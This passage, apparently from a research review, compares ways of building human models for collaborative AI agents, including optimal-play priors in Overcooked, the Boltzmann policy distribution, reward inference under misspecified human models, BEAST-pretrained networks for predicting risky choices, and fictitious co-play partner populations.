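Yang and colleagues describe models that start from optimal play as "vastly more data-efficient". Their experiment does not measure how much data the method saves, because they tested each kind of model with only one amount of data. To measure the saving, they would have had to train the plain clone on more and more games until it played as well as the other models. The experiment does show that, with at most 40 games from different kitchens, models served soup with the prior and none without it. The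 held-out games used to decide when to stop training also count as human data.

The simulated human probably also made the task easier than real people would have. It moves like a competent planner, so its behaviour is close to optimal play with random pauses. Yang and colleagues argue that the simulated human does not favour their method, since it scores far below the optimum. But the pauses account for most of that shortfall, and they are easy to learn. This could be tested with a self-play agent that waits at random on half of its steps. Such an agent would need only one number from human data, and it might predict this simulated human very well.

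The appendix describes two other simulated humans. One also makes noisy moves and sometimes chooses a task that takes longer, with its settings fitted to real players' actions. The other's settings are chosen to match real players' scores. In preliminary experiments, the method worked about as well with both. This is some reassurance, but the paper gives detailed results only for the simplest simulated human.

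Cornelisse and colleagues did vary the amount of human data, using real driving recordings and a related method. They first trained a clone on the recordings, then trained an agent from scratch by self-play, with a reward for reaching its destination safely and a KL penalty for moving away from the clone's action probabilities. The human data therefore guides the agent throughout training, and the penalty is part of the objective, as Well and colleagues would require of a prior. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which the agent caused a collision.

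| Human driving data | Self-play with a clone | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

Half an hour of driving data produced nearly all of the improvement, and the agent then did better than an imitation model trained on 52 days of data. With only ten minutes, the agent caused fewer collisions, but its total collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The other cars in these tests followed recorded paths and could not react to the agent, so the results may not carry over to live traffic. They still support the general idea that simulation can teach competence while a little human data corrects the style. They provide less evidence about copying weights, which Cornelisse and colleagues did not do.

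### People and shortest paths

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) tested how close people come to optimal behaviour in a game where a person and an AI agent move around an 8-by-8 grid and try to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers recruited 190 people, told them which goal to reach and recorded 30 games from each. They trained a neural network on about 136,000 decisions by 152 of the participants, and compared the network with a model that always takes the shortest path.

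For held-out participants, the shortest-path model predicted 44.6% of actions correctly and the neural network 79.0%. In a simpler game, where one person walked alone to a goal on a 6-by-6 grid, the figures were 71.3% and 84.2%. The games also differ in size, but the larger gap with a partner suggests that much of people's deviation from the shortest path comes from having someone else in the way, and these deviations are what a collaborative agent most needs to predict.

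The difference also affected teamwork. Yu and colleagues paired 400 people with five kinds of agent. An agent trained with the learned human model did significantly better than a self-play agent, but did not differ significantly from an agent trained with varied simulated partners and no human data. The best agent used a model of how people guess their partner's goal from the partner's movements.

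The alternative to starting from optimal play is starting from a network with random initial weights. Random guessing among five actions would be right 20% of the time, so the shortest-path model, at 44.6%, is more than twice as accurate. The figure may understate how purposeful people are, because a grid often has several equally short routes and a model that picks one can be wrong when the person takes another.

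A starting point can fit badly and still be easy to correct. The simulated human in Overcooked waits half the time, so a perfect planner that doesn't account for this waiting would predict at most half of its actions. Giving waiting a probability of 0.5 would make the planner an almost perfect model. Fine-tuning can make such a correction quickly, because cross-entropy heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a common action. The network also keeps what it has learned about where things are and how to reach them, which a person needs to know as much as an optimal agent does. Yu and colleagues' neural network had to learn all of this from 136,000 decisions. They did not test whether starting from optimal play would have reduced that number.

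Optimal play is a worse starting point when people consistently depart from it in situations that are rare in the recordings. Suppose one cook always lets the other go first at a narrow passage, and the self-play agent never does. The human model begins with the wrong expectation, and a handful of games may include too few of these meetings to correct it. Yang and colleagues suggest looking for priors closer to human behaviour. The Boltzmann policy distribution, for example, allows for people who repeat the same mistakes.

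## A prior over consistent habits: the Boltzmann policy distribution

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan propose a prior for people who keep making the same mistake. An engineer can compute it from a task's rules and reward, without any human data, and it adapts to a particular person within a single game. To create it, they changed one assumption of Boltzmann rationality, an older and widely used model.

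### Why Boltzmann rationality ignores a repeated mistake

A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions, such as one walk to work, and its return is the total reward collected along the way. Boltzmann rationality assumes that a person follows a trajectory τ with probability

*p*(τ) ∝ exp(β × return of τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and a very large β leaves only the best ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, applies the same idea to people's choices between two answers. Standard methods treat β as a fixed number for the overall noise in those choices, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

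Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a commuter. In a simplified version, route A takes ten minutes longer than route B, each extra minute reduces the reward by one, and β is 0.1. B is then e<sup>0.1 × 10</sup>, or 2.7, times as likely as A, so A has a probability of 27%. If the commuter takes A on Monday, the model still gives A a probability of 27% on Tuesday, and it would do the same after the commuter had taken A every day for a month.

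This happens because the formula describes the trajectories of one fixed policy, which chooses partly at random at every step. Once the current situation is known, earlier actions don't help the model predict the next one. An engineer could instead change the reward and conclude that the commuter enjoys route A. Laidlaw and Dragan rule this out by assuming the engineer already knows the reward, which is reasonable in a kitchen where both cooks want to make soup.

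The formula also assigns too much total probability to groups of similar options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four equally good trajectories, three of them nearly identical. Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of 1/4, so the three similar trajectories, which are effectively one route, get 3/4 in total. The paper's alternative gives 1/2 to the distinct trajectory and 1/6 to each of the others, and its predictions came closer to people's choices.

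### From single choices to habits

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person chooses a whole policy π and keeps to it:

*p*(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β*J*(π)).

Here *J*(π) is the policy's expected return, and μ(π), the base measure, is the weight the policy has before its return counts.

Suppose the commuter habitually takes either route A (habit A) or route B (habit B), but takes the other route on 5% of days. The prior favours habit B by the same 2.7 to 1. Taking route A is 19 times as likely under habit A (95%) as under habit B (5%), so after the commuter takes route A on Monday, the odds are 19 / 2.7, or about 7 to 1, in favour of habit A.

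| Days observed | Odds between the habits | Chance of A tomorrow, habit model | Chance of A tomorrow, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 to 1 for B | 29% | 27% |
| One on A | 7 to 1 for A | 84% | 27% |
| Two on A | 133 to 1 for A | 94% | 27% |
| One on A, one on B | 2.7 to 1 for B | 29% | 27% |

The example makes habit A look more likely than it would be under the full formula, where *J* adds up a habit's penalty over all future days, with later days counting for less. A habit that wastes time every day therefore starts out much less likely than a single slow walk. Laidlaw and Dragan accept that their model, like Boltzmann rationality, may not work for people who are far from optimal.

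The base measure sets how consistent people are assumed to be. For each situation, it draws the probabilities of the six actions from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. Its parameter α works like the two numbers in Beta(0.2, 0.2), the firm-habits prior for the cook at the counter, and Laidlaw and Dragan also set α to 0.2. Before the reward is taken into account, seeing a person choose an action once raises its predicted probability in the same situation from 0.17 to 0.55. With α = 1, it would rise only to 0.29.

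The base measure alone treats every situation separately. The return connects them, because some choices yield a high return only in combination. A cook who starts round the counter to the right and turns back halfway delivers nothing, so policies that go right at both points are more probable than policies that mix the two directions. Seeing the cook's first turn therefore helps to predict the second.

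### Building the prior in simulation

A policy in Overcooked has six probabilities for every possible situation, so nobody can list all the policies and weigh them. Laidlaw and Dragan train one neural network to produce many policies instead. Its inputs are the current situation and a latent vector of 1,000 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. Each vector produces a different policy, and keeping the same vector for a whole game makes the simulated player consistent.

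The network's policies should be as common as the formula requires. Training therefore minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the network's policies and the Boltzmann policy distribution. This is equivalent to maximising

average of β*J*(π) + entropy of the policies,

where entropy measures how varied the policies are. Without the entropy term, the network could produce the same near-optimal player for every vector.

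Nobody can calculate this entropy directly, so a second network, the discriminator, helps to estimate it. The discriminator looks at ten situations and the actions taken in them, and learns to tell the first network's policies from policies drawn from the base measure. If it learns this perfectly, its score for a policy is

*d*(π) = ln(density of π among the network's policies / density of π under the base measure).

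The first network then maximises the average of β*J*(π) − *d*(π). If it produces a policy 20 times as often as the base measure does, the penalty *d*(π) is ln 20, or about 3.0. Favouring the policy this strongly raises the average only if the policy's return makes up for the penalty.

Predicting a real person's next action requires working out which latent vectors fit their actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan first approximated the posterior over the vector's 1,000 numbers with a separate bell curve for each, which was slow and predicted less well than their second method. For that method, they drew 50,000 policies from the prior, simulated a game with each, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict every action from the current situation and everything before it, so they didn't need to calculate a posterior.

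The commuter example shows why this works. If a computer simulates 50,000 commuters from the two-habit prior, about 84% of those who take A on the first day will also take A on the second. A model trained on these simulations to predict the second day from the first will learn to update on evidence. After seeing A on the first day, it will give A a probability of about 84% on the second, which is the Bayesian answer.

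### Predicting real players within one game

Laidlaw and Dragan first tried the method on simulated people who walk around an obstacle to pick apples and carry them back. The latent vector had only two numbers, and after training, one controlled the direction on the way to the tree and the other the direction on the way back. The network learned these habits without being told to look for them. The model predicted these people better than Boltzmann rationality did, even when they chose a direction at random each time, because Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to a change of direction halfway, which these people never made.

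Laidlaw and Dragan then tested their model on the 2019 recordings of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each step, the model predicted a player's next action from that player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted about three minutes. A self-play policy and Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution had a cross-entropy close to that of a behaviour-cloned model trained on other people's games. For each kitchen, the paper shows a player who returns several times to the same situation and repeats the same poor action. The Boltzmann policy distribution comes to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting the better one.

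The paper describes the clone as needing "vast amounts of human data", but in these kitchens it learned from only six to eight games, or roughly 20 minutes of play, so that is all the data the prior replaced. A clone trained on hundreds of games would probably have predicted better. The clone also had no memory, whereas the model with the prior could use up to three minutes of play from the person it was predicting. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested a fairer comparison, a clone that starts with random weights and retrains after every step of the current game. It generally did worse than both other models, so the current game alone was not enough without a good prior.

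Waiting complicates these results, as it did for the models that started from optimal play. To test what the reward contributed, Laidlaw and Dragan trained another transformer on policies drawn from the base measure alone, which does not favour policies that make soup. It predicted about as well as the clone and the Boltzmann policy distribution, largely because it kept predicting that the player would wait. When the researchers left out the steps on which players waited, it predicted poorly. Boltzmann rationality did better than before, but the Boltzmann policy distribution and the clone were still more accurate, with the clone slightly ahead.

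The advantage over Boltzmann rationality is therefore smaller than in the headline figures, but it does not depend only on waiting. Assuming consistency also helped. The transformer predicted people better in all three kitchens with α = 0.2 than with α = 1, which represents more random behaviour.

### Training a collaborative agent with the prior

To test collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained an agent with partners whose policy was drawn anew from the distribution for each game. They then paired the agent with a human proxy cloned from held-out recordings, not with real people. It did consistently better than an agent trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. It scored close to an agent trained with a clone, but fell short in Forced Coordination, perhaps because the prior was less accurate on actions other than waiting.

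A second version of the agent could remember what its partner had done earlier in the game. It should have benefited most, since the prior is meant to let earlier actions reveal a habit, yet it did about as well as the version without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that such agents are hard to train. Theirs worked only when they gave it the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict actions.

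The test partner may be another reason. The proxy was a single model cloned from many people's pooled games and had no memory, so it may have had fewer distinct habits to discover than a real person. An agent without memory cannot adapt to its partner during a game, so its gain must have come from practising with a range of plausible players, which simulated partner populations also provide. The prediction tests are better evidence that modelling habits is useful.

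### Habits as short programs

Engineers can use this prior only where the reward is known. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of consistent habits but drops the reward. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain a person's actions so far, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours shorter ones. Each program gives a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and shares ε among the others, just as the commuter's habit allows for a 5% slip.

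In one test, ten people moved around a small grid with coloured blocks, and ROTE predicted their next actions from their first 20 steps. It was more accurate than behaviour cloning and two methods based on language models, and about as accurate as 25 people who made the same predictions. ROTE was better than these 25 people at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as going up if possible and otherwise down, but worse at predicting behaviour with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

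These results probably overstate how well the method works. The ten participants were acting out routines that the researchers had given them, so a simple program was bound to fit their behaviour. They also acted alone, and the researchers did not use the predictions to train a collaborative agent. The study shows that 20 steps can be enough to identify a routine if the person is following one.

### Structured and black-box models

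The commuter's habits and the soup reward are both structural assumptions, and people will violate them. Such structure still helped in the driving experiment by Swamy and colleagues. The structured model and the black-box neural network had both seen the driver only alone on the road, yet with the structured model the robot could merge in front of the driver from the start.

At that point the two models made very similar predictions, but they differed in how those predictions changed when the robot changed its plan. The neural network's predictions hardly changed, because its training data contained no reactions to other cars. The engineers knew that drivers avoid collisions and had built a penalty for being close to another car into the structured model, so it predicted that the driver would brake if the robot cut in. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting weight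 on this penalty, and recordings that showed no reactions, the structured model could have been just as unresponsive.

The structured model's lucky errors were clearest with an aggressive driver who wanted to stay in front of the robot. The model predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged. Merging was better in the long run, but the robot's short-sighted planner would have rejected it if the prediction had been correct. Predictions that are wrong in another direction could just as easily lead to a crash. The structured model also tended to do better when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and then tested them on altered ones.

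Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrids that would rely on structure when data is scarce and on flexibility when it is plentiful. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested one with real people. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Five people recorded 18 sessions, half with an experienced player as the assistant. The researchers compared models based only on reward, behaviour clones trained on the recordings, and a hybrid called piKL, which plans for reward but favours actions to which a clone assigns high probability.

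| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, a planning method | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL with that clone | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

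The game has over 20,000 possible actions. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 would give a cross-entropy of 9.9. The model closest to Boltzmann rationality did worse than that because it often gave high probability to the wrong actions. The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, as its small errors added up. The hybrid predicted nearly as well and built at about the speed of a person. It also seemed to produce the best assistants when the researchers tested each assistant with the other human models.

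The assistant trained with the hybrid significantly reduced the number of blocks that real people had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player and 4.0 for an expert human. Eighteen sessions were therefore enough for a useful human model, given a known reward for building. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include the Boltzmann policy distribution in the comparison, but they found that a clone with memory of the session predicted people better than one that saw only the current situation. This fits the idea that earlier actions reveal a person's habits or skill.

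### Inferring what a person wants

So far the engineer has known the reward. A collaborative agent often has to infer it from behaviour, and a wrong human model can then do more harm. Suppose a robot does not know which route the commuter prefers, considers A and B equally likely, and sees four days on A. Under Boltzmann rationality, each day multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers A by 2.7, so they reach 2.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 55 to 1. Under the habit model, the four days establish that the commuter has habit A, but that habit is only 2.7 times as likely in someone who prefers A as in someone who prefers B, so the odds are 2.7 to 1. After ten days on A, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 under Boltzmann rationality and still 2.7 to 1 under the habit model.

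*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured this kind of harm in simulation. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. Across the tests, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrational behaviour did when the robot modelled it correctly.

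No human model is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can cause large ones. For any recorded data set with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. For example, suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the robot sees them choose 0.9. The person could behave exactly as the model assumes unless their goal is close to 0, in which case settings very close to 0.9 become a billion times more likely. Choosing 0.9 is then evidence of a goal near 0, but the robot infers one near 1.

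Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues rule it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that an action which has become less attractive as the reward changes does not become attractive again as the reward changes further in the same direction. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

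average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person and the model,

where *c* is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the squared error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, as Hong and colleagues show with an example of their own.

They also tested the result with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the pad was from how they flew. As the researchers moved the robot's model of the human step by step from near-optimal flying towards a clone of the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is encouraging, but every intermediate model was a mixture of near-optimal flying and the right answer.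 Engineers who improve a model without knowing the right answer may not see such steady progress. The clone also stood in for the people, so the experiment could not reveal errors that the clone had missed.

All of these methods treat a person's policy as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that people are often still learning what they like or how to get it, as when someone tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. They study learners whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can do nearly as well as such a learner by copying their latest choice in each situation. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much more the learner values one option than another. This becomes possible under the stronger assumption that the person follows the Boltzmann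 formula with reward estimates that gradually become correct.

The commuter's habit model predicts poorly when the commuter is still learning. Someone new to the city might take A for forty days and then discover B. Each day on B cancels only one day on A, so it would take forty days on B before the model favoured B again.

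## Pretraining on choices generated by psychological theories

People depart from the best choice in regular ways that neither optimal play nor a known reward captures. Psychologists have described many of these departures, and a few of their theories are exact enough to predict what share of people will choose one option over another. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used such a theory to generate predictions for many artificial problems and trained a neural network to reproduce them. They then fine-tuned the network on the few problems for which they had human choices. The prior is the network's weights at the start of fine-tuning, as it is when weights are copied from optimal play.

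The problems were choices between two gambles, each a list of payoffs and their probabilities. Researchers have studied such choices for more than 70 years.

### What the theory adds to a blank network

Suppose option A pays 16 for certain, while option B has a 60% chance of paying 1, a 10% chance of paying 44, a 10% chance of paying 48, and a 20% chance of paying 50. B pays 19.8 on average, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants the highest average payoff. But B pays less than A 60% of the time, which will deter some people.

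The theory that Bourgin and colleagues used, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), treats a choice as the result of a partly biased mental simulation. A simulated person chooses B if

(average payoff of B − average payoff of A) + (imagined payoff of B − imagined payoff of A) + noise > 0.

The first bracket is 3.8 here. The second depends on how the person imagines the outcomes, and BEAST allows four ways. The table shows what each would lead to if the person imagined a single outcome and there were no noise.

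| How the person imagines the outcome | Imagined advantage of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| With the true probabilities | −15 in 60% of cases, otherwise 28 to 34 | 40% |
| As if all payoffs were equally likely | −15 in 25% of cases, otherwise 28 to 34 | 75% |
| Noticing only whether it is a gain or a loss | 0 | 100% |
| Expecting the worst | −15 | 0% |

BEAST repeats the calculation for 4,000 simulated people, who differ in how many outcomes they imagine, how biased they are and how noisily they choose. Its prediction is the share who choose each option. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* that BEAST assumes people doubt the stated odds and use the description to recall how similar choices turned out. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of risky choice, assumes instead that people believe the description and value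 each option separately.

An untrained network receives the two gambles as about a dozen numbers, with no indication that some are payoffs and others probabilities, or that multiplying each payoff by its probability is useful. It has to learn all of this from data. It also has to learn that people dislike an option that usually gives the worse outcome, even when its average payoff is higher.

BEAST still depends on human data. Its developers fitted the ranges of its settings to human choices (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024, *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*), and its four kinds of simulation come from earlier experiments. Pretraining on BEAST's choices therefore reuses data that psychologists have already collected.

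### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Bourgin and colleagues used the problems from two open contests, the Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018. They generated about 100,000 new problems in the 2015 format and 85,000 in the 2018 format, leaving out any that appeared in the contests. They used BEAST to predict the choice rate for each new problem, then trained a network with three hidden layers to reproduce these rates from the raw description of the gambles.

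They then fine-tuned the network on the human choice rates with a learning rate of one millionth, so that each training step changed the weights very little. Larger steps could have overwritten what the network had learned from BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. This would include the prior in the training objective and so address the criticism that initial weights alone are not a true prior.

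### Results in the two competitions

The error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed choice rates. An error of 0.01 means that predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

| Model | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, raw gambles only | 0.0739 | – |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 0.0070 | 0.0057 |
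| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

The pretrained network's error was 46% lower than BEAST's in the first competition and 31% lower in the second. It was also 24% and 16% lower than the error of the best earlier combination. The ordinary network in the first row comes from earlier work and may have had a different design, but Thomas and colleagues also found that networks trained only on the 2015 data did not generalise at all.

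The smaller gains are less certain than they look because the 2018 test had only 60 problems. When Bourgin and colleagues drew repeated samples of 210 problems from a larger data set, BEAST's error varied widely even between those samples.

"Little data" here means few problems, each answered by many people. Entrants in 2015 had only 90 problems to learn from. The full 2018 data set contains 694,500 choices by 926 people on 270 problems, or about 100 people per problem. The prior made up for a shortage of different situations, not a shortage of people, whereas an engineer with a few games by a few cooks has both shortages.

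### The advantage shrinks as data grows

To see how the benefit depends on the amount of data, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a set of 13,006 problems with an average of 16 people per problem, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained the same network design on increasingly large shares of the rest, starting once from random weights and once from the weights pretrained on BEAST.

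| Share of training data | Problems (approx.) | Error, random start | Error, pretrained | Advantage of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 416 | 0.020 | 0.0138 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | – | – | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | – | – | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | – | – | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00947 | 0.00945 | 0.00002 |

Pretraining lost about three quarters of its initial advantage by 416 training problems, and nearly all of it by 2,600. With about 416 problems, the pretrained network did slightly better than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all 10,400. With the full training set, the prior hardly changed the final error but still made training faster, which helped the researchers search for good network settings.

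The point at which a prior stops mattering depends on how the network is trained. When Thomas and colleagues rebuilt the network and trained it on the full choices13k training set, its error was 0.0100 with the prior and 0.0130 without it.

Theory can also constrain a network throughout training, instead of only being used to pretrain it. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built a mixture of classic theories that needed far less data to match an unconstrained network. It learns two curves for how people value payoffs and two for how they perceive probabilities, and small networks set how the curves are blended for each problem. The mixture correctly predicted the more popular option in 84.2% of new problems, compared with 84.8% for the unconstrained network.

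### Using the theory's prediction as an input

Another way to use BEAST is to run it on every new problem and give its prediction and the description of the gambles to a machine-learning program. The program learns when to rely on BEAST's prediction and when to correct it. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that a model of this kind won the 2018 competition. Several of the model's developers also worked on the pretrained network.

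Ho and Griffiths cite this contest as one in which fairly generic machine learning did better than psychological theories, but only the learning algorithm was generic, not its inputs. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second and was not significantly worse than the winner.

Plonsky and colleagues also express accuracy as a number of people. They estimate how many people a researcher would have to observe on a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The estimates were 23.7 for the winner, 22.7 for the runner-up and 15.2 for the entry without theory. The winning model therefore predicted choices in a new gamble about as well as the average choice of 24 people would. This direct measure of how much human data a model can replace would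 be useful in collaborative tasks too.

The winner's inputs included BEAST's overall prediction and separate measures of the tendencies behind it, such as how often one option pays more than the other. Removing either kind of input made the winner's predictions worse.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2025), the later journal article, calls this model BEAST-GB, after gradient boosting, the learning algorithm it uses. On two large data sets, it predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks that had plenty of data to learn from. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than using people's behaviour in one setting directly as the prediction for another. A theory can therefore remain useful when data is plentiful, at least if the learner receives the theory's prediction as an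 input instead of having to store it in weights that later training changes.

BEAST-GB also predicts choices at least as well as GPT-4o, a much larger general model. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) compares the two after giving both the same 935 problems from choices13k for training and validation. On 104 new problems, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104. They were equally good at predicting the more popular option. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so we can't infer much from these results about how well current language models would do with the same data.

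### When the theory is wrong or does not fit the setting

The choice of theory strongly affects accuracy. In 2019, Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest the predictions of different theories and trained it on 182 problems that had no feedback or hidden probabilities. Combining the forest with BEAST reduced the theory's error from 0.0100 to 0.0092. Combining it with a version of prospect theory that allows for random variation reduced the error from 0.0198 to 0.0190, which is still about twice the error of BEAST alone. The comparison slightly favours BEAST because its settings came from a larger set of choices.

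A learner can correct some of a theory's errors much more easily than others. A version of prospect theory that predicts the same choice for everyone had an error of 0.1406 on its own, but 0.0232 once the random forest could adjust its predictions. Those all-or-nothing predictions were consistently too extreme, which a learner can fix with little data. Plonsky and colleagues point out that even a theory that always predicted the reverse of the right choice rate would be as useful to such a learner as one that predicted the right rate. A theory that treats two situations alike when people do not is harder to correct, because the learner has to find the difference in the data.

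Thomas and colleagues found both kinds of error when they moved models between data sets. Their pretrained network, fine-tuned on the 2015 laboratory choices, had an error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems but 0.0277 on choices13k. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0253 on choices13k, so fine-tuning had improved the network's predictions of laboratory choices but made its predictions on choices13k slightly worse.

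Much of the gap came from noisier choices online. In some problems, one option is at least as likely as the other to reach any given payoff, and more likely to reach some. In the laboratory, the share of people who chose this better option was nearly always between 84% and 100%, while online it ranged from 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues therefore adjusted the laboratory network's predictions as if 28% of the online participants guessed and the rest chose less decisively, which reduced the error to 0.0153. They estimated the share of guessers and the drop in decisiveness from the whole choices13k training set, but estimating two numbers should take far less data.

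The prior also helped a network trained on choices13k to predict the laboratory test problems. The network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0194 for one that started from random weights. But BEAST without any fine-tuning had an error of 0.0098, so training on ten thousand problems from a different setting had partly erased a prior that suited the laboratory problems.

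Pretraining on a theory helps even less when people don't receive the information the theory needs. Marantz and Plonsky tested 1,000 choices between gambles described in words, without payoffs or probabilities. One description presented an option as appealing for its consistency. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on these choices gave an error of 0.0121. Training it first on 20,000 numerical problems answered by BEAST gave 0.0123, while training it first on real people's answers to numerical problems gave 0.0110. The worst model, with an error of 0.0395, used a language model to judge each description on features taken from BEAST, such as which option had the better worst case, and predicted choices from those judgements alone. A person who asks a robot for help in a kitchen also communicates through words and gestures rather than probabilities.

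### From gambles to teamwork

These models predict the average of a group, but a collaborative agent usually works with one person. The 2018 competition had a separate contest for predicting individuals, in which entrants received 625 choices from each of 30 people, 25 on each of 25 problems, and had to predict the same people's choices on five further problems. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming that each person would behave like the average of the others, of whom at least 90 had faced the same problem. Peterson and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned their mixture of theories to individuals, with an error of 0.058 against 0.063 for prospect theory, but they did not compare it with predictions based on the average person.

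A gamble also lacks most of what makes teamwork hard to predict. The competition participants chose between the same two options 25 times, and nothing they did changed the next choice they faced. In Overcooked, a wrong prediction can put the simulated cook in a place where the next prediction is worse. A gamble also has no shared goal and no partner whose plans matter. Plonsky and colleagues came closest to adding a second person in 2019, when they applied their method of combining theory with machine learning to two data sets from games in which players take turns. In both, the method predicted choices better than the theory alone. However, the players were not working together on a task, and the method used the theory as an input, without pretraining.

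Neither Bourgin and colleagues nor the later studies of gambles tested pretraining on a theory in a collaborative task. The most similar method in Overcooked is the Boltzmann policy distribution, whose transformer also learned from simulated players. Laidlaw and Dragan did not fine-tune the transformer on recordings of people, so their experiment does not show how much a few human games would have improved it.

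To apply the full method, engineers would need a theory that gives a probability for every action in any kitchen. One candidate is the human model that Knott and colleagues built by hand. Engineers could use it to generate as many games as a network needs for pretraining, then correct the network with a few real games. But as with optimal play, the network could learn habits that the theory leaves out only from the real games.

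## Simulated partners adjusted with a few human games

An engineer without a theory of how people cook can still generate any number of games by having simulated agents play with one another. Those games contain many ways of dividing the work, but the engineer can't tell from them which ways people use. Some researchers try to simulate so many styles of play that they don't need human games. Others use a few human games to find the simulated styles that most resemble people.

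### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a partner population, a set of simulated agents for a collaborative agent to train with. They started 32 agents from different random weights and trained each one by self-play. Because the agents trained separately, they could develop different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. They saved three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the agent when it earned half its final reward, and the fully trained agent. This produced 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

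Strouse and colleagues then froze these partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the set, a method they call fictitious co-play. The partners could no longer learn, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

With a human proxy, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the agent had trained with both finished and unfinished partners, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished partners alone. One likely reason is that people spend much of the game standing still, which finished self-play agents rarely do. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further gain.

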